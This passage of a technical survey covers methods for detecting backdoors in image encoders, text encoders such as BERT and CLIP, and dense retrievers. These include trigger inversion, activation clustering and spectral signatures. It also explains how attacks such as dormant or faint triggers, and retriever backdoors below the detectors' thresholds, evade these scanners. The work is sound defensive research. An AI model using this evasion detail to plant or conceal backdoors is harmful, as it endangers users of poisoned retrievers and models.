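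SSL-Cleanse first embeds a set of unlabeled images and groups the embeddings into clusters, which it treats as classes. For each cluster, it inverts two triggers that make the embeddings of images from other clusters resemble that of an image from this one. One search penalizes the area of the mask, which suits patches, and the other the overall strength of the change, which suits faint patterns like CTRL's. It then applies the outlier test from Neural Cleanse and flags the encoder if any cluster's trigger has an anomaly index above 2.

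Zheng and colleagues tested it on 600 clean and 600 backdoored encoders, using only the two attacks that DECREE misses, and its accuracy was 81%. Their counts work out to 75% of the backdoored encoders detected and 12% of the clean ones flagged. It flagged 9% of the clean encoders trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 15% of those trained on a set of images with 100 classes. This increase is what one would expect if each additional cluster gave the outlier test another chance to flag a clean encoder.

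The result also depends on choosing a sensible number of clusters. On the set with 100 classes, a standard rule suggested 20. Zheng and colleagues smoothed the measure behind that rule and got the correct number, and detection accuracy rose to 80%, which they report as a 30% improvement. A scan took about 20 minutes.

SSL-Cleanse can also use a trigger it has found to repair the encoder. It adds the trigger to half of the training images and trains the encoder to give them the embeddings they would have without the trigger. The attack success rate fell below 2%, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by about one percentage point.

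UNICORN addresses triggers that are not patches. Along with the mask and pattern, it searches for a pair of neural networks that convert an image into another representation and back. A distortion that affects every pixel may be a small, fixed change in the new representation. The search also keeps the altered image looking similar to the original and requires the trigger to work whatever else the image contains. On classifiers with a backdoor triggered by warping the image, the triggers it recovered succeeded on 99.95% of images, compared with 62% for those from Neural Cleanse.

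Wang, Mei and colleagues applied it to an encoder by replacing the classification loss with the similarity between triggered images and one reference image. They tested it on BadEncoder, an attack that fine-tunes an encoder so that triggered images get embeddings close to those of the attacker's reference images. Averaged over three targets, the recovered triggers had an ASR of 97.0% in a downstream classifier, compared with 97.9% for the attacker's triggers.

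That is a good reconstruction, but it is weak evidence for detection. The reference images came from the classes the attacker had chosen, which a real defender would have to guess. The test included no clean encoder, so it doesn't show how often the search would find an equally effective trigger in one. BadEncoder's trigger was also a plain white square, so the experiment provides little evidence of whether UNICORN finds image-wide triggers in encoders.

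CLIP-Inspector searches directly for image-wide triggers. It has no mask, and lets every pixel change by at most 4/255 of its range. For each candidate class $c$, it looks for the change $\delta$ that maximizes the average of

$$s(x+\delta, c) - \max_{c'\neq c} s(x+\delta, c')$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity between the image and the text for a class. This is the same kind of score margin that decides which document a retriever ranks first. The scanner then flags the model if one class stands out from the rest by how reliably its trigger works and how easily the search found it.

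Jindal and colleagues developed CLIP-Inspector for CLIP models that a service provider adapts by prompt tuning. The provider leaves both encoders unchanged and trains a small extra network that adjusts the text side for each image. A backdoor in this network barely changes the image embeddings, so a collapse test on the image encoder can't detect it. With 1,000 unrelated images and 50 candidate classes per model, CLIP-Inspector judged 47 of 50 models correctly. Its AUROC was 97.3%, against 49.5% for an adapted version of Neural Cleanse. The candidate list always included the true target, and the paper gives no way to find a target outside the list. *InverTune* (2025) describes another inversion method for CLIP, which optimizes a mask and pattern using both the image embedding and its alignment with the text.

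### Retests in 2025 and 2026

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, ran DECREE on much larger encoders, of the kind that language models use to process images. It still easily detected BadEncoder's backdoors, the kind it was built to find. It missed a backdoor with an almost invisible trigger over the whole image, because the encoder reacted to any other change much as a clean encoder would. *IPBA* (2025) reports that DECREE also missed another barely visible trigger in encoders that several parties trained jointly, where every score was above 0.1.

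Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, tested DECREE on a backdoor that stays dormant until the victim fine-tunes the model on clean data. DECREE flagged none of their 10 clean models, none of the 5 with a dormant backdoor and none of the same 5 after fine-tuning. The dormant result is unsurprising, since the trigger had almost no effect before fine-tuning. Afterwards the trigger worked on 87% of images, so DECREE missed five active backdoors. This may be because the attack trains the model to output a chosen class and doesn't require triggered images to have nearly identical embeddings, which is what the collapse test looks for. Neural Cleanse flagged one of the five fine-tuned models but identified the wrong classes.

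CLIP-Inspector was the only detector that worked in that study. After Jin and colleagues adapted it, it flagged all five of their backdoored CLIP models, and a repair based on the triggers it recovered reduced the attack success rate to 2%. The detector does not apply to the other architectures they attacked.

All of these retests come from researchers presenting a new attack, who had a reason to choose backdoors that DECREE would miss. They show that evasion is possible, but not how common such backdoors are. Clean encoders rarely score below 0.1, so a low score is good evidence of a backdoor. Given these results, though, a high score is evidence only against a patch trigger that collapses the embeddings.

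Some newer methods, including *DeDe* (2024) and *BackdoorIDS* (2026), screen individual inputs while the encoder is in use instead of testing whether the encoder contains a backdoor. *BackdoorIDS* credits DECREE as the first method to detect backdoored encoders. DeDe trains a decoder to reconstruct images from the suspect encoder's embeddings and flags inputs that it reconstructs poorly. Jin and colleagues found that, on the dormant-backdoor attack, DeDe rejected 79% to 89% of clean inputs and its AUROC was close to chance.

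### From pixels to words

The collapse objective works for a text retriever almost unchanged. It uses only the encoder's output vectors, so queries can replace the images, and the search needs neither documents nor relevance judgments. If text behaves like images, a modest number of public questions would be enough, and they wouldn't have to resemble the retriever's training data. The 0.99 requirement would probably have to be lower, since a retriever backdoor doesn't need a full collapse. But lowering it also makes a clean encoder easier to collapse, which narrows the gap that the score depends on.

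DECREE's mask does not carry over to text triggers. Its optimizer improves the trigger in small steps, which relies on intermediate values such as a pixel that is 30% sticker and 70% original, and there is no word partway between "rice" and "bread". Feng and colleagues give this as the reason that DECREE doesn't handle text triggers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *Assimilation Matters* that the defender doesn't know how long the trigger is. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens (words or pieces of words) and a trigger of $k$ tokens, there are $V^k$ candidates, which is 27 trillion for a vocabulary of 30,000 and a three-token trigger.

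The size score also loses most of its meaning in text. In a 224 × 224 pixel image, the 0.1 threshold allows a patch of about 5,000 pixels, and the score can take almost any value below the threshold. In text, the smallest possible trigger is one token, and one word added to a nine-word question is a tenth of the input. A rare token that activates a backdoor is therefore the same size as a harmless extra word.

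At the other extreme, a long insertion dominates a query as a full-size sticker dominates an image. If a defender adds a paragraph about refrigerators to every question, even a clean encoder will place the questions close together. A text scanner could instead fix the insertion at one, two or three tokens and measure how much collapse the best trigger of that length produces. The defender would then need a baseline for the collapse expected from a clean encoder at the same length, which DECREE's threshold for images cannot provide.

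## Trigger inversion in text encoders

Like DECREE, a scanner for text looks for a small input change that activates a backdoor, but the change consists of words. A vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V^k$ triggers of length $k$, which soon become too many to test one by one. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and 1,000 tests per second, an exhaustive search would take 30 seconds for one-token triggers, 10 days for two tokens and about 860 years for three. Even a single word can be several tokens long. BERT's tokenizer, for example, splits the common test trigger "cf" in two.

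Gradients could shorten the search, but they don't fit text well. A language model first replaces each token with a vector from a lookup table. These token vectors are different from the embedding the model outputs. Everything after the lookup is continuous, so a scanner can calculate how the output would change if a token vector moved slightly. But the moved vector almost never matches a token in the table. Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023) explain in *LMSanitator* that optimizing token vectors to recover a trigger usually fails to converge or ends in invalid tokens.

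### Searching over word probabilities

PICCOLO and DBS, two scanners from 2022, replace the choice of a word with a set of probabilities. Each word $i$ in the vocabulary has an adjustable score $w_i$ and a token vector $e_i$, and the candidate trigger is a weighted average:

$$e_{\text{trigger}} = \sum_i p_i\, e_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{w_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{w_j/T}}$$

The optimizer adjusts the scores in small steps, and at the end the scanner reads off the most probable words.

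With this approach, a blend of words can activate the backdoor even when none of the words does so alone. DBS addresses this by lowering the temperature $T$ during the search. Suppose three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At $T = 1$ their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At $T = 0.2$ the first word has a probability of 0.993, so the trigger is almost a single word. PICCOLO instead checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the words the search found. It also replaces the tokenizer with a differentiable module that works on whole words, which keeps the search from assembling meaningless fragments.

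Both scanners search for words that produce a chosen class label, so using them on an encoder requires a classifier on top. Wei and colleagues tested PICCOLO this way on 12 language models they had backdoored with POR, an attack that trains the model to output a fixed vector whenever a trigger is present. They trained a four-class news classifier on each model and ran PICCOLO five times per class. The search converged in 8 of the 240 runs, and all 8 found adversarial inputs, which are words that change the label without any backdoor, instead of a real trigger.

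Wei and colleagues plotted the loss around a solution. PICCOLO could reach a solution from a much smaller region for the fixed-vector backdoor than for an ordinary backdoor with a target label, and peaks in the loss surrounded that region. PICCOLO's word module also makes the optimization harder by deepening the network.

The comparison is limited. Wei and colleagues removed PICCOLO's final word check because it assumes that the backdoor is in the classifier, and they did not run DBS. They argue that DBS differs from PICCOLO only in how it escapes poor local solutions, which doesn't help if the search never reaches the right one. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

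### LMSanitator: finding the output vector

LMSanitator, the scanner by Wei and colleagues, searches for the attacker's output vector rather than the trigger. It targets attacks like POR, in which the attacker doesn't know what task the victim will use the model for. The attacker picks a vector $v$ for each trigger $t$ and trains the model $f$ so that $f(x \oplus t) \approx v$ for any text $x$, where $\oplus$ means inserting the trigger into the text. Attackers usually plant several triggers with different vectors, hoping that at least one will fall in a class useful to them.

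The scanner inserts seven trainable token vectors at a random position in a clean sentence and keeps the model frozen. Let $F(\hat x)$ and $F(x)$ be the model's outputs for the altered and original sentences. The scanner trains the vectors to minimize a weighted sum of three losses.

The distance loss is $L_D = -\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{MSE}(F(\hat x), F(x))]$, where MSE is the mean squared difference between coordinates. The loss falls as the inserted vectors move the output away from its normal position. A trigger moves the output much farther than an ordinary word does.

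The diversity loss makes the outputs for different sentences alike, which is the collapse that DECREE looks for. The loss is the negative entropy of each output coordinate across a batch of sentences. Entropy is highest when all sentences have the same value in that coordinate. For a batch of 32, the maximum is $\ln 32 \approx 3.466$, and LMSanitator discards any result with an entropy below 3.446.

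The path loss keeps the search from returning to vectors it has already found. If those are $c_1, c_2, \ldots$, the loss is $L_P = -\max_i \mathrm{MSE}(F(\hat x), c_i)$. As printed, this formula pushes the output away from the farthest known vector, though pushing it away from the nearest would suit the purpose better. Even so, on one BERT model, the search found three distinct vectors in 53 attempts with the path loss, compared with only two in 1,000 attempts without it.

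Most of the loss surface is flat, so a single attempt often fails. In early tests on RoBERTa-large with one planted vector, about one attempt in 20 succeeded. LMSanitator therefore restarts from different tokens, 30 times to test a model for a backdoor and up to 1,000 times to collect as many vectors as possible. It begins each attempt with large steps and cuts them to a hundredth of their size once the gradient becomes large.

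LMSanitator uses two checks to remove false positives. It discards a result if the inserted vectors contain values outside the range of the real token vectors, since an extreme input can distort the output of any model. It also discards a result if the vectors changed the outputs without making them similar to one another, which happens in clean models too. If any result remains after all the restarts, LMSanitator reports a backdoor.

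### How well LMSanitator works

Wei and colleagues measured an accuracy of 92.8% on 960 models. Their counts give 29 false alarms among the 480 clean models and 40 misses among the 480 backdoored ones, with 27 of the misses on RoBERTa-large. Before testing, they built five backdoored models of each architecture to tune the thresholds, and a defender would have to repeat this work for every new type of encoder.

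In a separate test, the scanner searched for every planted vector in 42 backdoored models with six backdoors each and found 239 of the 252. It also found 11 of 12 in two backdoored models that the developers of another attack, NeuBA, had published on the Hugging Face model hub. Some of the vectors it found matched no single trigger and turned out to be combinations, such as the output when two triggers appear in one sentence.

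The recovered vectors can also screen inputs while the model is in use. LMSanitator reduces each vector to the signs of its coordinates and compares them with the signs of the model's output for each new input. If at least 80% match, it treats the input as triggered. It deletes words one at a time, then two at a time and so on, until the match disappears, and passes on the remaining text. In most experiments, triggered inputs matched on more than 90% of signs and clean ones on less than 70%.

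This filter reduced the attack success rate below 5% in 50 of 72 experiments and below 1% in 40 of them. For this test, Wei and colleagues added the attacker's vectors that the search had missed, so these results are a best case. The filter also depends on the encoder staying frozen, because a victim who fine-tunes it may move its outputs away from the stored vectors. The experiments used prompt tuning, which adapts a model to a task by training a few extra parameters and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

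### AMDET: looking inside a single text

*Assimilation Matters* (Wang et al.) presents AMDET, which scans the text encoders of CLIP-style models for backdoors. It relies on a sign that appears within a single text, so it does not need to compare texts.

A transformer, the kind of network used in all these encoders, keeps a vector for every token and updates it layer by layer. Each update mixes in information from other tokens in proportion to attention weights. In a clean encoder, most of the attention goes to a marker at the start of the text. Wang and colleagues found that a trigger draws the attention to itself, and all the token vectors then become similar, an effect they call feature assimilation. The average cosine similarity between token vectors in a triggered text was typically around 0.8, well above the level in clean texts.

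A simplified calculation shows why this happens. Suppose every token takes a share $a$ of its new vector from the trigger and the rest from itself, and that the original vectors all have length one and are at right angles to each other. The cosine similarity between two of the new vectors is then

$$\frac{a^2}{a^2 + (1-a)^2}$$

At $a = 0.5$ this is 0.5, and at $a = 0.9$ it is 0.99. Wang and colleagues also prove the general case, but their proof assumes stronger concentration on the trigger. It explains why concentration makes the vectors alike, but not why every backdoor would cause concentration. As further evidence, they found that concentration and similarity increased almost together as they trained a backdoor.

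The scanner inserts one trainable token vector $v$ directly after the opening marker of each text $P$. It then minimizes

$$L(v) = -\sum_{i,j}\cos(h_i, h_j) + \lambda\cos\big(f(P), f(P\oplus v)\big) + \gamma\cos\big(f(P\oplus v), f_{\text{ref}}(P\oplus v)\big)$$

summed over the texts, where $h_i$ is the encoder's output vector for token $i$ of the altered text and $f_{\text{ref}}$ is a clean reference model. The first term makes the tokens alike. The second moves the text's embedding away from its original position, and the third moves it away from the reference model's embedding of the same altered text. Minimizing this last term is the same as maximizing the departure measure $D(t)$. For the reference, Wang and colleagues use the official CLIP model or an earlier model of the same family and assume that it is clean.

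Because $v$ stands in for the whole trigger, the scan doesn't require knowing the trigger's length. On CLIP, AMDET detected more than 90% of backdoors at every trigger length from 1 to 15 tokens.

AMDET detected no backdoors without the reference term, and 49% without the term that makes the tokens alike. Without the term that moves the embedding away from its original position, it detected all of them, but only 56% of its alarms were correct. Flagging every model would have given 50%, because half the models in the test set are clean. The paper gives $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ as 0.1 in one place and 1 in another, so anyone reproducing the method would have to check the published code.

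### The backdoor-like feature in OpenAI's CLIP

Wang and colleagues also ran this search on clean encoders, including OpenAI's official CLIP, and found vectors that behave like triggers. When they inserted such a vector into different prompts for an image generator that uses the CLIP text encoder, the generator ignored the rest of the prompt and produced nearly identical pictures. They call this a natural backdoor feature and attribute it to a general weakness of neural networks, like universal perturbations, which can fool an image classifier on almost any picture.

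The search can choose any vector, even one that matches no token a user could type. This freedom makes the optimization possible, but it also makes a successful search weak evidence of a backdoor on its own, so the finding doesn't mean that someone attacked CLIP.

AMDET tries to separate natural features from planted ones by the shape of the loss around $v$. It evaluates the loss on a grid along two perpendicular directions and estimates the curvature at each point. The surface looked like a smooth bowl in backdoored models and was irregular in clean ones. AMDET reports a backdoor only if at least 80% of the curvature values are positive (the surface bends upward), the token similarity exceeds 0.8 in 99% of test texts, and the cosine similarity between the altered and original embeddings is negative in 95% of them.

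Wang and colleagues' explanation for the bowl is not fully convincing. They argue that backdoor training explicitly optimizes the trigger feature, so it lies at a minimum of the loss, and that a clean model's feature does not. But the scanner optimizes $v$ in both models, so a completed search should end near a minimum in either one. The difference may still be real, since testing for it improved their results. Raising the required share of positive values from 60% to 80% raised the share of alarms that were correct from 63% to 76%, while detection fell from 100% to 97%.

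Wang and colleagues ran their main test on 1,800 backdoored text encoders and 1,800 clean ones that they had fine-tuned on image captions. They report an F1 score of 89.90%, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of backdoored models detected). A scan took about five minutes on one consumer graphics card.

| Encoder | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
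| CLIP | 87–88% | 91–92% |
| LongCLIP, a version for longer texts | 88% | 95–98% |
| SigLIP, trained with a different loss | 100% | 79–80% |

If the clean models were split evenly between the settings, these figures imply false alarms on about 13% of clean CLIP and LongCLIP models and none on SigLIP. In the additional tests on CLIP, precision was only 76% with the settings that Wang and colleagues recommend. The paper does not explain why this differs from the main results.

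### Patronus: searching for real words

In *Patronus*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object to methods that look for an output vector, because fine-tuning shifts a model's outputs and a vector recovered beforehand may no longer match. Patronus instead searches for the trigger words, which stay the same.

The method starts from a measurement on a BERT model. In a clean copy, adding a trigger word left the output for each text almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the original. In a backdoored copy, that similarity was 0.08, and the outputs for triggered texts had a similarity of 0.99 to each other. Outputs for texts with different triggers also formed separate groups.

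Patronus searches for several triggers at once, eight by default. It inserts each candidate trigger into its own copy of the clean texts and calculates a version of InfoNCE, the loss used to train retrievers. Two texts count as a matching pair if they contain the same trigger or are both clean, and all other pairs count as non-matching. The loss is low when texts with the same trigger have embeddings close to each other and far from those of clean texts and texts with other triggers. Patronus keeps the model frozen and lowers the loss by changing the trigger words, rather than the model's weights as in retriever training.

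To choose a replacement, it uses a gradient shortcut. For a current trigger $t$ with token vector $e_t$, the best replacement is estimated as

$$t' = \arg\min_{w}\ (e_w - e_t)^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_t} L$$

The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as the token vector moves, so its dot product with the step from $e_t$ to $e_w$ estimates the effect of switching to word $w$. One gradient calculation can rank the entire vocabulary. The estimate assumes that the loss is roughly linear between the two word vectors, which are often far apart, so the more careful version of Patronus keeps several of the best combinations and compares their actual losses. For words made of several tokens, it uses a word-level table like PICCOLO's, with 7,000 dictionary words of up to six tokens each.

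The scanner then tests each candidate word on clean texts. It reports the word as a trigger if adding it lowers a text's similarity to its original version below 0.4 and raises the similarity between different texts above 0.9.

Zhao and colleagues detected 435 of 436 backdoored models across eight types of language model and flagged none of 15 clean ones. Fifteen clean models are too few to show that false positives are rare, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a 21% chance of flagging none of them.

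Finding every trigger was harder. In a test with 1,080 planted triggers, Patronus's most thorough setting found 99% to 100% of single-token triggers but only 77% to 86% of whole-word triggers. A faster setting found fewer triggers but took much less time. Zhao and colleagues ran LMSanitator on the same models, and its longest search found 90% to 93% of the single-token triggers and 61% to 76% of the whole-word triggers. LMSanitator also took longer in every case, 20 to 104 hours for 30 models, compared with 12 to 32 hours for Patronus.

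Only about half of the words that Patronus flagged in backdoored models were the attacker's triggers. Zhao and colleagues explain the others as side effects of planting several triggers together, since the extra words produced outputs similar to combinations of the real ones. These extra words do little harm when a defender only wants to know whether a model has a backdoor, but they make the list unreliable for identifying the attacker's triggers.

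### Why Microsoft's scanner needs a model that writes

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that avoids most of the search for a trigger. It works on generative language models, which produce text one token at a time and tend to memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the formatting marker that comes before a user's message and samples continuations under 510 different settings. The output often contains complete poisoned examples, including the trigger.

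The scanner then looks for strings that recur in the leaked text and scores short pieces of them by how the model reacts. In the backdoored models that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied, a trigger changed the normal answer and made the output less varied, and the other tokens in the prompt put little attention on the trigger tokens. Finally, the scanner adds the ten highest-scoring pieces to ordinary prompts and compares the answers with and without them.

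The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that outputs a fixed sentence. It also detected five of six models that write insecure code when the input contains the trigger, and it flagged none of 13 clean models.

An encoder that outputs only vectors has no direct equivalent of the first step, since it has no next token to sample. Contrastive training also teaches a model only where to place queries and documents relative to each other, not how to reproduce its training text. A retriever built from a generative model may still have the parts needed to write text, but the poisoned pairs would not have trained it to write out the trigger. Without leaked text, the scanner would have to search the whole vocabulary.

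Some of its other signals could carry over. A retriever has no output probabilities, but a defender can measure how far a candidate word moves the query's embedding, as the distance loss in LMSanitator does. The attention signal would need care, because the other tokens attended weakly to the trigger in the generative models but strongly in Wang and colleagues' CLIP encoders. A detector tuned to one pattern could miss the other.

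### From these encoders to a retriever

None of these scanners' original tests included a dense retriever. The closest experiment is by Xu and colleagues, who adapted the search with trainable input vectors to backdoored retrievers and called it soft-prefix inversion.

| Scanner | What it searches over | Needs a clean reference | Models in its tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO, DBS | Probabilities over words | No | Text classifiers, and in Wei and colleagues' test of PICCOLO, classifiers on 12 pretrained language models |
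| LMSanitator | Seven inserted token vectors | No | BERT, RoBERTa and four related families |
| AMDET | One inserted token vector | Yes | Text encoders of CLIP, LongCLIP and SigLIP |
| Patronus | Real words | No | 15 pretrained language models, mostly of the BERT type, and a small test on the generative model GPT-Neo |
| Microsoft's scanner | Strings from leaked text | No | Generative models |

Many retrievers, including the ones that Karpukhin and colleagues built, are closely related to BERT-type encoders, so the architecture is a smaller obstacle to applying these results to retrievers than the type of attack. The backdoors in these tests send every triggered text to one fixed vector or one chosen embedding, far from where it started, and a retriever backdoor doesn't have to move a query that far.

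In the earlier example with three documents, the trigger that pushed the storage advice out of the top two results moved the query from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. AMDET requires a negative similarity and Patronus requires one below 0.4, so both would judge this model clean even if they found the exact trigger. LMSanitator's default threshold requires a mean squared difference of at least 0.1 per coordinate, but for two vectors of length one with 768 coordinates, that difference is at most 4/768, or about 0.005. With this default, LMSanitator would never report anything for a retriever that scales its embeddings to length one.

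LMSanitator's runtime filter would also be less reliable. Suppose triggered queries have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the planted document. If the coordinates are roughly normally distributed, about 80% of their signs will match, which is the filter's threshold. Questions about the document's subject that lack the trigger could come close to that level, because a good retriever should place them near the document.

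A defender can lower all of these thresholds, but the natural feature in CLIP shows the risk of flagging a clean encoder. A free vector can move even a clean encoder's output a long way, so a looser threshold needs to be checked against clean retrievers of the same type. Limiting the search to real words, as Patronus does, reduces that risk and would suit a trigger such as "author".

Trigger inversion does not help with triggers that are not words, such as a topic or a pattern of grammatical errors. Zhao and colleagues argue that style triggers are easy to catch by other means, because rewriting a sentence in the style of the Bible changes almost every word and gives the texts an average similarity of 0.99. The grammatical errors that Long and colleagues used are much less conspicuous, because learners of English often make them.

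## Finding outliers among embeddings

A defender whose data already contain some triggered inputs can look for them by computing a vector for every input and checking which vectors don't fit in with the rest, without having to reconstruct the trigger. Two methods from 2018 do this for classifiers. Both assume that the defender trains the model on data from someone else, who may have added poisoned examples, which carry the trigger and a label the attacker chose.

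### Spectral signatures

Suppose an attacker adds pictures of cars with a small mark to the class "cat". Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, reasoned that a classifier will learn to represent the mark strongly, because it is such a reliable clue to the label. The poisoned pictures should then stand apart from the real cats. Their method trains a network on the suspect data, takes the vector $R(x_i)$ that a late layer produces for each example, and handles one class at a time:

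1. Subtract the class mean $\hat R$ from every vector.
2. Find the top singular vector $v$ of the resulting matrix, which is the direction along which the class varies most.
3. Give each example the score $\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\big)^2$, its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the defender thinks the attacker could have added, and train again from scratch.

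The table applies this to ten invented examples from one class.

| Examples | Vectors | Minus the mean (1, 0) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clean | (0, ±2) | (−1, ±2) | 1 |
| Two clean | (0, ±1) | (−1, ±1) | 1 |
| Two clean | (1, ±1) | (0, ±1) | 0 |
| Two clean | (−1, ±1) | (−2, ±1) | 4 |
| Two poisoned | (5, ±1) | (4, ±1) | 16 |

After centering, the squares of the first coordinate add up to 44 and those of the second to 16, so $v$ is (1, 0). Removing the three highest-scoring examples takes out both poisoned ones and one clean one. Without the poisoned pair, the sums would be 4 and 14, and $v$ would point along the second coordinate. The method relies on a few distant points pulling the leading direction toward themselves.

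Tran and colleagues prove that the effect is strong enough if a share $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned, neither the clean nor the poisoned group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, and the squared distance between the two group means is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$. To meet this condition, the means must be about $11\sigma$ apart at 5% poisoning and about $24\sigma$ apart at 1%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, though it shows why rare poison is harder to find.

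The experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, with 250 or 500 poisoned images added to one class. In the cat class, adding car images marked with the trigger raised the largest singular value from 1,017 to 1,884, but the second largest only from 892 to 1,031. In the main results, the trigger worked on 74% to 99.9% of test images before the removal step. After removal and retraining, that rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The same test on raw pixels did not work, so the separation comes from the learned representation.

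An attacker can defeat the spectral test by giving poisoned images representations much like those of clean images in the target class, as *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) does. The test marked 135 images as suspicious in a class with 100 poisoned ones. For most pairs of source and target class it caught no poisoned images, and in the best case it caught almost half of them, even though the experimenters had specified which class to inspect.

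### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also examine one class at a time. They take the activations of the last hidden layer, reduce them to ten dimensions with independent component analysis, and split them into two clusters with k-means. The algorithm returns two clusters even for a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether the split indicates poisoning.

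The quickest check is to compare cluster sizes. In classes with 15% poisoned data, one cluster usually held about 15% of the examples, while clean classes split more evenly, at worst 70 to 30. The silhouette score, which measures how much closer points lie to their own cluster than to the other, is another check. Clean classes scored at most 0.11 and poisoned ones between 0.09 and 0.33, so the ranges overlap. Chen and colleagues got the best results by training a new model without one cluster and then using it to classify that cluster. The new model classifies real speed-limit signs as speed limits, but it tends to classify stop signs that carry the trigger and a false label as stop signs.

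On handwritten digits with 10% poisoning, the clusters matched the ground truth for 99.97% of examples, compared with 58.6% for clusters of raw pixels. The method also worked perfectly on movie reviews, where the poisoned examples were positive reviews that were labeled negative and ended with the signature "travelerthehorse".

### What the class label contributes

A class might contain natural subgroups that look like poison, and both teams tested for this. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and still separated the poisoned examples with 99.9% accuracy. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into "pets", and their method removed every poisoned image from that class in all eight runs. Chen and colleagues suggest that their method still works because the network has to learn to tell 7s, 8s and 9s from the digits that the attacker used as a source, but not from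 one another, since they share a label.

Contrastive training removes this protection, because each query has its own positive document and the encoder has to separate a question about storing rice from one about cooking it. Ordinary queries therefore form many well-separated groups that are unrelated to any backdoor.

To see how this affects the spectral score, suppose the ten examples above are queries on two subjects. The four clean points with a positive second coordinate move up by 5, and the other four clean points move down by 5. The squares of the second coordinate then add up to 316, against 44 for the first, so $v$ points along the difference between the subjects. The clean queries score 36 or 49 and the poisoned ones score 1. A defender who removes the highest-scoring queries would discard clean ones and keep both poisoned ones. With real queries, the leading direction might reflect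 topic, length or language.

Clustering has the same problem. If 900 queries are in English and 100 in Spanish, k-means may well split them by language, and the size check would then flag the Spanish queries as suspicious. Retraining cannot resolve this either, because queries have no labels for the retrained model to predict.

Grouping queries by the document they retrieve is a poor substitute for grouping inputs by class. In a classifier, the target class holds many clean examples, and the poisoned ones stand out against them. A planted document may attract only triggered queries, leaving no clean queries in its group to compare them with. If triggered queries are instead steered to an existing article, they may not be outliers at all, because the backdoor places them among ordinary questions about that article.

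### The geometry of text encoders

Text encoders often give unrelated texts a high cosine similarity, and a few directions account for much of the variation among their embeddings. The contrastive loss allows this because it depends only on differences between scores. At a temperature of 0.01, an encoder that gives matching texts a similarity of 0.8 and unrelated texts 0.7 already has a loss close to zero, so training does little to push the similarity of unrelated texts toward zero.

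If embeddings of length one have an average similarity of 0.7, they have a large part in common, and the variance around their mean is only 0.3. The spectral test removes the common part by subtracting the mean. The common part doesn't affect k-means, which uses only distances between points. A detector that uses raw cosine similarity has more trouble. Two triggered queries with a similarity of 0.8 look close, but if both contain the common part equally, their remaining parts have a cosine similarity of only 0.1 / 0.3 = 0.33.

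The dominant directions weaken both tests more. Suppose that one direction, perhaps query length, accounts for a tenth of the variance, or 0.03, and that the triggered queries lie at a squared distance of 0.3 from the mean of the clean ones, in some other direction. By a formula in the proof by Tran and colleagues, a group with share $\varepsilon$ at squared distance $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ to the variance along the line between the means. If 1% of queries are triggered, they add about 0.003, a tenth of what query length contributes. They would have to make up more than about 10% of the collection before the top singular vector turned toward them. The trigger word "author" in the attack by Xu and colleagues occurs in far fewer questions than that.

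Independent component analysis helps by giving its components equal weight, but usual implementations first discard all but the directions with the largest variance. A trigger direction with 1% of the variance may not be among the ten that remain. The spectral test could inspect several singular vectors instead of one, but it would then flag more clean queries. With a clean reference model in the same embedding space, a defender could also apply the tests to the difference between the two models' embeddings of each query. This should largely cancel the effects of topic and length, although ordinary fine-tuning would also produce leading directions in the differences.

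### Evidence from code search

Neural code search is a form of dense retrieval in which a model embeds a question in plain language and returns the code snippets with the closest embeddings. Researchers have tried both activation clustering and the spectral signature test on it. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) describes activation clustering for code models in general, which runs every training example through the model and clusters the activations of the last hidden layer. The spectral test can still run on each class separately when code models do have labels, as in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025). The attacks in that paper succeeded every time, even with 1% of the training data poisoned.

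Outlier detection has performed poorly on code search. In *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (2023), activation clustering found fewer than 35% of the poisoned snippets and wrongly flagged more than 10% of the clean ones. The spectral test found fewer than 10% of the poisoned snippets. If 1,000 snippets in a collection of 100,000 were poisoned, a detector that found 35% of them with a false positive rate of 10% would flag 350 poisoned snippets and 9,900 clean ones. In *BadCS* (2023), another attack on code search, the spectral test's best recall was 28.85%.

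The *BadCS* experiments also included a detector that masks each token in turn and checks how far the output vector moves. It found 71% to 100% of poisoned examples for some single-token triggers. When the trigger was a whole statement of code, it found none in pretrained models, perhaps because masking one token leaves most of the statement in place. Xu and colleagues have since evaluated both classic tests beyond code, on two general text retrievers, E5 and Contriever.

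### Sparse or dense neighborhoods

A detector can measure how crowded each embedding's neighborhood is instead of looking for a leading direction or a small cluster, and this requires no classes. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to CLIP's training data of images and captions. An attacker can implant a backdoor by pairing triggered images with captions about bananas, for example, and 0.01% of the data can be enough.

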